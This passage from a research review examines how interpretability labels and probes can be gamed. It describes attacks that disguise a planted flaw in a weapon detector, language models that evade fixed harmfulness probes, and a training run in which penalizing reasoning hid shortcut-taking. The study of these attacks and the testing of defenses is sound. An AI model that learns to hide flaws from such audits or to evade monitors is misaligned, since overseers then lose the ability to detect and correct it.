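Bareeva and colleagues also used the attack to hide a flaw that an audit should find. They built a weapon detector by adding a small classifier to the image network of CLIP ViT-L/14, and deliberately trained it to treat assault rifles as harmless. They also computed a direction in CLIP's activations that distinguishes assault rifles from other pictures. Before the attack, the synthetic image for this direction clearly showed a rifle, so an auditor could have noticed that the "rifle" feature pushed the detector toward "no weapon".

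After the retraining, the synthetic image showed a gentoo penguin. The table compares the detector and the feature before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons recognized | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the synthetic image to the penguin picture | 0.60 | 0.88 |

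The feature still separated rifles from other pictures perfectly and had gained only a slight preference for penguins. A describer given the synthetic image would probably have written "penguin", which would have hidden the flaw. The retraining took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

Bareeva and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds features with an SAE, but they computed the rifle direction from pictures they knew showed rifles, which makes the scenario less realistic. An auditor who trained a new SAE on the altered network might find a somewhat different direction, and the researchers did not test whether the synthetic image for that direction would also show a penguin.

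### Comparing the image with photographs

As a defense, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the feature's top photographs as well. Their attack tries to preserve activations on real images, so the photographs should still show the true concept. In both cases where they measured this, the nine top photographs had much the same content before and after the attack.

They also compared the top 100 photographs before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either list. The ratio was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, so about 91 and 72 of the 100 photographs stayed. No penguin appeared in the rifle feature's top 100. The wolf spider unit's top 100 had one Dalmatian, in first place, so an auditor who looked at only the top photograph would have seen the attacker's picture.

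In some other tests, the attack changed the top few photographs considerably, and the true concept reappeared only further down the list. An auditor should therefore sample well beyond the first nine photographs. The collection must also include whatever the feature detects, and one reason to use synthetic images is to find gaps in the collection.

Varying the start of the search might also help, since the attack depends on knowing where the search begins. But Bareeva and colleagues found that the attack worked against MACO, a newer visualization method, without being adapted to it, though they have not tested every variant.

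### Changing the photographs and the synthetic images together

Comparing synthetic images with the top-ranked photographs doesn't help if the attacker has changed both, as in ProxPulse, a later attack by Nanfack and colleagues. They chose two target photographs and retrained the network so that every channel in a layer responds strongly to them and to all images very close to them. The search for a synthetic image then tends to end near the targets, and photographs that share traits with them rise in the ranking.

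After the attack, nearly all the synthetic images for AlexNet's last convolutional layer showed the same pattern, with an average similarity of 0.98 between channels. Accuracy fell from 56.5 to 56.0 percent. The attack also worked on a late layer of the much deeper ResNet-152, where accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Such uniform images would look as suspicious as the layer full of goldfish. The attack shows that a developer can destroy both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that each feature can be given its own plausible false image. When Bareeva and colleagues tried ProxPulse on the wolf spider unit, it hid the spider but didn't produce an image resembling a Dalmatian. Similarity to the spider text fell from 0.29 to 0.24, while similarity to the Dalmatian text rose only from 0.23 to 0.24. However, they were comparing ProxPulse with their own method, and ProxPulse was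 originally meant for whole hidden layers.

### How pruning exposed the attack

Nanfack and colleagues found a weakness in their own attack when they looked at circuits. A feature's circuit consists of the earlier channels and connections that produce its activation. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes an automatic way to extract one, which scores each small filter connecting two channels by how much it contributes to the feature's activation, keeps the highest-scoring filters and sets the rest to zero. The remaining network should compute nearly the same feature.

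ProxPulse completely changed the synthetic image for channel 37 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer of its circuit stayed the same. When the researchers kept only 30 percent of the connections, the synthetic image looked like the original again. The false image evidently depended on connections that contributed little to the feature's normal activation, and pruning removed them.

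An auditor could use this as a test without the original network. The auditor would compute the synthetic image with all the connections, prune the network and compute the image again. A large change would be a warning sign. But Nanfack and colleagues demonstrated this on only a few circuits and judged the images mainly by eye. Heavy pruning might also change the synthetic images of unmanipulated features, so the auditor would first need to know how often that happens.

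### Changing the circuit too

The same researchers then designed CircuitBreaker, an attack on circuits. It is meant to preserve the synthetic image of the final feature while lowering the scores of the filters that used to matter most for it. The circuit-extraction program then picks different earlier channels, which changes the account of how the network builds the feature.

Nanfack and colleagues tested the attack on ten features in each of three AlexNet layers, one feature at a time, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the published version of the study, they report that the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. The attack was less effective when they targeted 30 features at once. They show two circuits from that test, one of which changed noticeably while the other hardly changed.

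CircuitBreaker keeps the final feature's synthetic image close to the original, so it doesn't defeat the pruning test for false images. No one seems to have shown an attack whose chosen false image survives pruning. An attacker could try producing the false image through connections that pruning keeps, but those connections also matter for the feature's normal activation, so this would probably be harder to do without changing the feature.

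### Did the explanation change, or the feature?

A misleading synthetic image is evidence of gaming only if the feature still behaves as it did before the manipulation. The studies differ in how well they preserved that behavior and in how they checked it.

| Attack | What changed | What the method tried to preserve | Evidence about the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | Synthetic images | The unit's response to photographs | Same answers on 98.6 to 99.5% of photographs |
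| Silent units | Synthetic images | The channel's response to photographs | Same answers on all photographs tested |
| Gradient Slingshots | Synthetic images | The layer's activations on a sample of photographs | AUROC fell by 0.02 at most |
| ProxPulse | Synthetic images and top photographs | The network's outputs | Rank correlation of 0.75 in one layer and −0.28 in another |
| CircuitBreaker | The feature's circuit | The network's outputs and the feature's synthetic image | Activations stayed close to the original |

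The evidence that the explanation changed rather than the feature is strongest for the fooling circuit and silent units, because they are built to leave the response to photographs almost unchanged. The evidence is also strong for Gradient Slingshots, although the wolf spider unit did change somewhat, since 28 of its top 100 photographs dropped out of that set. In these cases, a label based on the synthetic image would misdescribe the feature.

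For ProxPulse, the rank correlations suggest that the manipulation only disguised the features in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but actually changed those in the layer before it, where a new label might be correct.

CircuitBreaker left the feature much the same but probably changed how the network computes it. Circuits extracted after the attack reproduced the feature's original activations about as well as the old circuits had, as long as they kept more than half of the connections. The new circuit may therefore accurately describe the altered network. An auditor could check this by deleting the connections that mattered most before the attack. If the feature still responds to the same photographs, the network no longer depends on those connections.

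## Can training pressure spoil the labels without anyone intending it?

A developer who sincerely wants readable features can end up with misleading labels without deliberately retraining the network to produce them. This can happen if the labels affect which network the company releases or how the network learns.

### Looking, choosing and training

A developer who only reads the labels after training has ended puts no training pressure on them, so they are wrong only as often as the labeling method usually is.

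Choosing between networks by their labels also puts some pressure on the labels. Suppose a program scores how harmless each network's labels look, and the score is the sum of the network's real harmlessness and an independent error that averages zero, each with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 networks will score about 2.6 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is error, because picking the highest score favors lucky errors as much as harmless features. The same thing happens when a developer reads the labels, adjusts the training and relabels the network until the result looks right.

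Using the labels in the training loss adds the most pressure. Selecting among the 20 networks can only favor errors that those networks already have. Training adjusts millions of weights thousands of times to improve the score, so it can produce errors that no ordinary network would have.

### Units that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts from a photograph, such as "red breast" or "hooked bill". A second, usually simple, part then predicts the class from those estimates. Each concept unit is trained to match a label chosen in advance, so nobody needs a describer. But the unit may also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage.

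In an invented example, a unit named "red breast" gives these values for four equally common species:

| Species | Red breast? | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | 0.6 |
| Bullfinch | Yes | 0.9 |
| Wren | No | 0.4 |
| Sparrow | No | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit's output is correct for every bird, so a test of concept accuracy shows no errors. But the unit's exact value also reveals the species, and the second part of the network can use that information.

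*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score for this, called concept-to-task leakage (CTL). In the version that Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use, the leakage of one concept is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y))

Here y is the class, c is the concept's true value and ĉ is the unit's value. H(y) is the amount of information needed to identify the class, and I is how much of that information the concept provides. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. Knowing whether the bird has a red breast provides 1 bit, half of what is needed. If the unit's value provides both bits, its leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

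The score measures one concept at a time, so small leaks in many units can matter more than a low average suggests. It also doesn't measure information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found average leakage of 0.052 for the standard one and 0.108 for the worst. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as another source of leakage.

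### Closing the leak with yes-or-no concepts

One remedy is to let each unit pass on only a yes or no. The "red breast" unit would then give the same output for the robin and the bullfinch. Alshami and colleagues tested three models of this kind and found almost no leakage. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a standard concept bottleneck model, which passes on graded values, and that of an ordinary classifier with no concepts.

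| Model | Birds (CUB) | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 73 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard model, graded concepts | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| Three yes-or-no models | 72–73 | 9–10 | 52–70 |

Closing the leak did not reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, but it made the model useless on PartImageNet because that dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even a classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every concept reached only about 12 percent accuracy there.

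This comparison also shows how much the standard model leaked. Its units identified their concepts correctly 99 percent of the time, so an auditor who checked their names against photographs would have found them nearly perfect. But the model classified 71 percent of the images correctly, about six times as many as the true concepts allow, so most of its accuracy must come from information that the units' names don't describe.

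Yes-or-no units can still respond to the wrong thing. Alshami and colleagues tested six models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one feature had been swapped for another. The models detected the new feature only 28 to 34 percent of the time, worse than chance, and the yes-or-no models did little better than the rest. The researchers think the models memorize which concepts go with which species. If so, a unit named "yellow bill" may respond to everything typical of a yellow-billed species and fail on an unusual bird.

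They also measured how much of the evidence for each concept came from the part of the image that shows it. The share was around 16 percent on PartImageNet and 5 percent on Pascal-Part, for both kinds of model. On the bird photographs it ranged from about 22 to 68 percent, depending on the model and the method used to trace the evidence, so these figures are less certain.

### When the names come from a vision-language model

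Hand-made concept labels are expensive, so developers often train on labels from a vision-language model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared four models trained on such labels with one trained on human labels. No other vision experiments come closer to training a network on a describer's output.

They measured leakage differently, by first ranking the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, from least to most. They then added the concepts one at a time, and at each step trained two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true values and one from the model's values. If the model's values give better predictions, they carry information about the answer that the true values don't. The score averages this advantage over all the steps and has a maximum of 1.

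The table shows this score next to each model's F1-score on its task. The tasks were detecting whether a computer-drawn scene contains a red pill shape (Shapes3d), classifying a celebrity as male or female (CelebA), and identifying a bird's species (CUB).

| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d, F1 | Shapes3d, leakage | CelebA, F1 | CelebA, leakage | CUB, F1 | CUB, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
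| CBM | People | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Naïve | LLaVA's answers | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP similarities | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP similarities | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO, an object detector guided by text | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, all four models with machine-made labels did at least as well on the task as the model with human labels, although their concepts matched human annotations less well. The model trained on LLaVA's answers had almost the highest possible leakage. On Shapes3d, only about a third of CLIP's positive labels were right, and CLIP found less than a third of the concepts present. LF-CBM, which learned its concepts from CLIP, still recognized the red pill almost perfectly, so its units evidently held useful information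 that didn't match their labels.

A model with low leakage can still be untrustworthy. VLG-CBM leaked little on Shapes3d, but its answers were hardly better than guesses. On CUB, every model had low leakage.

These figures don't separate leakage caused by training from leakage that was already there. LaBo had the highest leakage on Shapes3d, even though it doesn't train its concept units and passes CLIP's similarities straight to the final layer. Most of the other models learn their concepts before the task, so training on the task could not have added information to the concepts. Graded scores apparently carry extra information from the start, and the final layer learns to use it.

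In other cases, the problem comes from the loss itself. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that a natural-looking loss from earlier research on explanations can cause unintended leakage, even though the loss's developers presumably wanted honest explanations.

### Training for a high interpretability score

Some researchers want to train ordinary networks to have features that people find easy to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) published more than 130,000 human responses to tests of how well people understand individual units. It proposed that a program could learn to predict such results, and that developers could then optimize networks for a high predicted score.

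Finding a score that consistently predicts interpretability is hard. The 2023 study tried two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, and neither was meaningfully related to the human results. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which collected over 15,000 responses on six vision transformers, found that features with more localized activations are easier to interpret. It recommends training for this property and notes that DINOv3, a capable vision model, was already trained this way. The two studies used different networks and tests, so both results may be right. But a developer who relied only on the 2023 study would conclude that localization doesn't predict interpretability, and one who relied only on the 2026 study would conclude that it does.

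An alternative is to ask people directly during the search for a good model, as Lage, Ross and colleagues did in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). The simple measures that best matched people's preferences seemed to differ between datasets, which is another reason to distrust any single score.

Studies of training choices often judge the result with an automated score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave features a clearer meaning but also made more of them redundant. A penalty that encourages sparse activations improved interpretability overall. The scores agreed with human judgments in separate tests, but neither training method targeted the scores. The agreement seen on ordinary networks may not hold when a network is trained to raise a score.

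The same problem affects SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a reweighted SAE loss and reports higher automated interpretability scores. To score a feature, one language model describes it from five texts that activate it strongly. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating texts and five random ones. Five random texts will rarely reveal that a description is too broad. Earlier tests of scoring methods found this weakness even with 25 random texts. The higher scores could therefore reflect better features, broader descriptions or both.

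In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained part of an SAE directly on concept labels from a vision-language model and on outlines from a segmentation model. They measured whether its facial concepts described the face better than the background. The error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as in the face, compared with about 1.0 times for a rival method. But the SAE had learned from outlines of facial features, so the test was close to the training target. A better check would have used something the training didn't include.

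Training an SAE, unlike training the target network, leaves that network unchanged. The pressure instead affects which directions the SAE picks out. Even random directions in BERT had top examples that looked meaningful, so an SAE trained for neat labels might find directions that the network hardly uses. This is an inference that no study seems to have tested.

### Choosing a model by its score

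Pressure from selection is easier to find in published work, because researchers routinely compare SAEs by their scores. Alshami and colleagues tested five models that discover their own concepts. To score each model, they had a vision-language model describe the image regions behind each concept, and they treated many different descriptions of one concept as a sign of mixed meanings. Two SAE-based models, MSAE and CFM, were among the worst by this score, although user studies had found their concepts mostly clear. A developer who chose by the score would probably have rejected two of the better candidates.

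The researchers replaced it with a score that groups image regions by visual similarity, and the new score agreed with the user studies. Their evidence for the new score is limited, because they designed it after the first score had produced an unwelcome result and because the user studies came from the models' developers.

A score can also change when the features don't. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) examined a common score based on how similar the embeddings of a feature's activating images are, and found that it depended strongly on the choice of embedding model. Some models place all images close together, which inflates the score for almost any set of images. A developer could get higher scores by switching to one of these models, and might sincerely regard the switch as a technical change.

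People could settle such disagreements, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) criticizes studies of vision SAEs for often leaving out user tests, and adds that researchers still dispute which scores to use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a feedback loop when developers use automated interpretability to improve models, in which the scores may reach their maximum without anyone understanding the models better.

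No published study appears to show a vision network learning to game its describer. A researcher could test for this by training a classifier with a penalty based on one describer's labels, relabeling it with a different describer, and checking both sets of labels on new photographs. For now, the closest evidence comes from language models and is only an analogy.

### Fixed and refitted probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Like a feature label, it attaches a name, such as "harmful", to a direction in the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for improving three language models. Two of them readily answered harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to make the third more honest.

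In each step, the model wrote replies and a probe gave every token a score z, with positive values for the unwanted property. The loss for a token was

max(0, 1 + z)

so it disappeared once z fell to −1 or lower. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models went on answering harmful requests. Their average harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how this is possible, suppose harmful text scores 2 and harmless text scores −2. If training lowers every score by 3, to −1 and −5, the loss is zero. But the two kinds of text are still 4 apart, and the replies don't have to change.

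The researchers then refitted the probe after every update, using the same labeled texts and the model's current activations. In the example, the new boundary would be halfway between −1 and −5, so harmful text would again be on the wrong side despite the shift. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially. The third model's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. General abilities stayed close to their original level.

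New probes could still detect both properties afterward. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This makes sense if the models had learned to write different replies while still recognizing harmful text.

Part of the reduction in harmfulness came from useless answers, which a probe for harmfulness would not penalize. The models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Many other replies were broken text, especially from one of the models. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

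### Would refitting protect feature labels?

Relabeling a network throughout training would resemble refitting a probe, because the labels would follow the features as they changed. But the describer would stay the same, and so would its blind spots. If CLIP can't distinguish two kinds of picture, repeated relabeling with CLIP won't reveal that a feature responds to only one of them.

A language model can lower a probe's score by writing something else, which is what the developer wants, but an image classifier doesn't produce its own inputs. If a developer penalizes it for representing a person's gender in a fixed set of photographs, it can only change how it processes them. That may remove the information about gender or only hide it from the probe. The success with refitted probes in language models is therefore weaker evidence about image classifiers than the failure with fixed probes.

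*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses another safeguard that is hard to transfer to image classifiers. It trained a language model to make fewer false statements, but applied the probe to a frozen copy of the model that read the replies. Training could change the replies but not how the frozen copy processed them. Learning the intended behavior was easier here than evading the probe, although the researchers say more optimization might change that. Training an image classifier doesn't change the photographs, so a probe on a frozen copy would give each one the same score throughout, and the classifier would learn nothing from it.

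### Equal behavior, unequal readability

Ordinary training choices can also make a model harder to interpret, even when nobody has trained it against an interpretability tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or believing false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the models showed a given quirk about equally often. In nearly all cases, the rates were within 6 percentage points of a reference model's rate.

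They then tried four ways of detecting the quirk from the activations. One used a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, which is similar to a describer. Success varied widely between models with equally strong quirks. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest or hardest to detect, but it was often harder to detect in models that acquired it during a normal training phase than in those that acquired it in a separate step at the end. It was usually much harder still to detect in models that had learned it from another model's replies. SAEs gave too little useful signal to include in the main comparison.

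If two networks have the same flaw but only one shows it in readable features, a developer who compares them by their labels will think the other is safer and prefer it. This favors networks with hidden flaws, though neither the developer nor the training process aimed for that. The models had only about a billion parameters each and deliberately planted quirks, so results may differ for larger models with natural flaws.

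### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read that reasoning as well as the activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

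The figures come from a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any model that Google released. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

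In a similar run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably made the model stop mentioning them. A developer who judged the penalized run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model had improved a lot.

The parallel is loose because written reasoning is a model's own output, not a label for one of its features. But the developers in this case did not want to hide anything and had not planned to train on the reasoning.

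### Should developers train on internal readings at all?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers need readings of a model's internals mainly to detect when training has gone wrong, and a reading that training has targeted can no longer show this. Language models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. The fixed probe and the Gemini run support the argument, because in each case the reading improved but the behavior did not.

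The researchers who refitted the probes reject a complete ban. They argue that training on outputs has the same weakness, since a model can learn to produce answers that only look right. Internal readings might be harder to game this way. *Features as Rewards* adds that developers have few other good training signals for some important behaviors, including alignment. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is more cautious but favors experiments on both the benefits and the risk to interpretability tools.

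The two sides disagree mainly about whether training that targets one reading leaves the others informative. The refitted-probe study is the best evidence that it can, but it covers only two properties in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also picked the versions with the best behavior among those that kept at least 95 percent of their general abilities. They leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimization.

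Even if it does, the result helps people who read feature labels less than it seems to. Fitting a new probe requires examples of the property, so the auditor must already know what to look for. But people often read labels to find problems nobody has thought of yet. If training has changed the features so that a problem no longer appears in any label, the auditor won't know to fit a probe for it.

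## Which labeling methods are harder to game?

Many newer labeling methods score better than MILAN on ordinary networks, but a higher average score doesn't show that a method withstands an attack. A method could label 90 percent of features correctly instead of 80 and still let an attacker change any label they choose. For each method, an auditor needs to know which point of influence it protects, what its developers measured, and whether anyone who knew how it works has attacked it.

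The studies of the methods below do not appear to report any adaptive attacks, so we can only infer how robust these methods are from how they work and from attacks on older methods.

| Proposal | What it might protect against | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting images | Objects or text that only accompany the feature's concept | Accuracy on ordinary networks |
| New generated images | Tampered probe images | Accuracy and compute cost |
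| Agents that run experiments | Unrepresentative top images | Accuracy, failures and cost |
| Sampling the whole activation range | Changes limited to the top images | Accuracy, with human raters |
| Private probe images | Tampered or hand-picked images | Indirect evidence only |
| Agreement between describers | An attack on one describer | How attacks transfer between embedding models |
| Labels based on effects | A disguised response to images | Effects on outputs, with no attacker |
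| Statistical guarantees | Chance variation in the probe set | Simulations and resampling |

### Subtracting what similar images share

A feature's top images usually show more than the thing it detects. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often appear in cartons. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), pairs each top image with a contrasting one. It picks the image with the most similar CLIP embedding from those that activate the feature less than average. A cat in a carton might be paired with a cat on a rug.

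The contrasting images enter the process twice. First, a vision-language model receives a grid of nine top images and a grid of nine contrasting ones. The prompt asks for three concepts that all the top images share and the contrasting images lack. Second, the program uses the pairs to score the candidate labels. If p is the embedding of a top image and c that of its contrasting image, both of length one, it computes

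v = p − γ (p · c) c

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The program multiplies each v by the feature's activation on the top image, adds up the results, and picks the label whose text embedding matches the total best.

Suppose the embeddings have only two directions, one for "carton" and one for "cat". The cat in the carton is at (0.6, 0.8) and the cat on the rug is at (0, 1), so their dot product, p · c, is 0.8.

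| γ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no subtraction) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature, as a percentage of the feature's highest activation on the probe set. Each row of the table shows averages over 200 features. CSP extends SemanticLens, and Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, which uses the whole activation range. The last column shows results with labels from the contrastive prompt added to the candidate list.

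| Features | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | CSP | CSP, added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 34.6 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| ResNet50 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| CLIP, standard SAE | 29.0 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| CLIP, SAE with a fixed number of active features | 50.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

The gains are consistent but modest. For one SAE feature, CSP changed the label from "spider" to "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. But Linear Explanations scored higher than CSP (0.276 against 0.242) on a test that correlates activations with the label over many photographs.

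Subtraction can also make a label wrong. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. CSP removed so much of what the animals had in common that the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ set to 0.5, the label was "African elephant". In a test on skin photographs, where the top and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96, full subtraction lowered the correlation score from 0.183 to 0.122 when the eight diagnoses were the only candidate labels.

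An attacker who supplies probe images could cause this failure on purpose. For each dog photograph that activates a dog feature, the attacker adds a near-copy, perturbed to push the activation below average. If the perturbation barely changes the CLIP embedding, the copy becomes the contrasting image. At a similarity of 0.98, full subtraction leaves a vector only a fifth as long as the original embedding, and little of it is about dogs. This attack is an inference, but the skin photographs show that very similar pairs cause problems even without an attacker.

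CSP probably offers little protection against images altered to fool the describer. Suppose an altered image has a similarity of 0.87 to the attacker's text, as in the ImageBind experiments, and the contrasting image is an ordinary photograph of the attacker's concept, with a similarity of 0.29. Even full subtraction can then lower the altered image's similarity only to about 0.66.

Contrasting images are more promising against coincidences. If a horse feature's top photographs all carry a ranch's name, pictures of the ranch's barns with the same name would help remove "ranch" from the label, provided the probe set contains such pictures.

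### Testing each label on new pictures

Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect already used generated pictures to choose among five candidate labels. LINE, from Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the results to propose further candidates. It needs the feature's activations but not the network's weights, and works as follows:

1. The program runs 50 photographs of each ImageNet class through the target network. It starts a scoreboard with the five classes that activate the feature most and five random ones, and scores them on generated pictures.
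2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept with varied lighting and camera angles.
4. The feature's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

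For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. The language model proposed "weightlifting" in the third round, which scored 1.46 and won. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The winning label omits pool tables, although they activated the neuron more strongly than dumbbells did. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow one meaning and neglect others.

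The table shows scores averaged over six networks. The first score is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph does. The second is the correlation, across photographs, between the feature's activation and how well the label fits the photograph according to SigLIP, a CLIP-type model.

| Score | LINE | LINE without the ten rounds | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
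|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Photographs (correlation) | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

The rounds clearly improved the first score, which is close to what they optimize, but hardly improved the second. The comparison is also unfair to Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers, because its code had a bug there.

LINE took between 381 and 534 seconds per feature, and image generation accounted for 88 percent of the time in a detailed measurement. At the 411 seconds measured for a ResNet50, labeling all 2,048 channels in its last layer would take about 234 hours. LINE is therefore practical for checking a single suspicious feature, but slow for labeling a whole network.

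LINE is probably hard to game through altered images. It generates its own test images and gives the language model only names and scores, so no model can misdescribe a photograph. An attacker could still tamper with the photographs used to compute the initial class scores, but LINE then rescores those classes on new images.

Because Stable Diffusion XL is public, a developer could still retrain the target network to respond differently to its pictures, much as Geirhos and colleagues' fooling circuit treated search images differently from photographs. An auditor could switch to another generator without telling the developer. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tried one called FLUX, the correlation score stayed nearly the same (0.046). But switching might not help if the network recognizes generated pictures in general.

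### Letting an agent design the experiments

Unlike LINE, which follows a fixed procedure, an agent can choose its own experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, MAIA, built from the vision-language model GPT-4V. MAIA writes short programs that find the photographs that activate a feature most, generate pictures, edit existing ones and measure the activations. For example, it might add antelope horns to a picture of a horse to test whether a feature responds to the horns. MAIA can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images without seeing the first copy's hypothesis, which is meant to limit confirmation bias.

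Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. For each unit, another language model used the label to write prompts for images that should or should not activate the unit. MAIA's labels predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools. But they report that MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few images.

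A later comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, was less favorable. They ran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o on 100 neurons in each of two networks. On the first attempt, MAIA gave no description for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other. Labeling cost $65 and $116, including the repeats. Three open vision-language models failed when used in place of GPT-4o, for instance because they could not write working code. Current models are much better at such tasks, so these failure rates are probably out of date.

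How thoroughly an agent tests a label also depends on its instructions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tells its agent to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses about a classifier's bias. But *AnyBottle* tells MAIA to treat the top images as primary evidence and generate very few pictures, and lets it answer without any experiment if the top images seem decisive. If an attacker has altered those images, MAIA may accept the false label without testing it. However, MAIA must also state whether experiments confirmed its answer or it relied only on the top images, and auditors should require the same disclosure.

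Even a thorough agent uses a vision-language model to interpret images, so altered pixels or text in an image could mislead it. The agent could detect the mistake by running experiments on new images, but how often current agents would do so is unknown.

### Sampling the whole activation range

A developer who wants to change a feature's label with little effect on the network will try to change only which images activate the feature most. A method that uses every activation is much less sensitive to this. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 1 on 100 dog photographs and 0 on 900 others, ten of which show goldfish. The developer retrains the network so that the goldfish photographs activate the feature at 1.2. The top ten images are now all goldfish, but over all 1,000 images the activations correlate at 0.93 with "dog" and only 0.34 with "goldfish".

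Human raters can check labels in this way, but showing them every image is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three raters each look at all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would cost about $600 per label. Their raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the photographs, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

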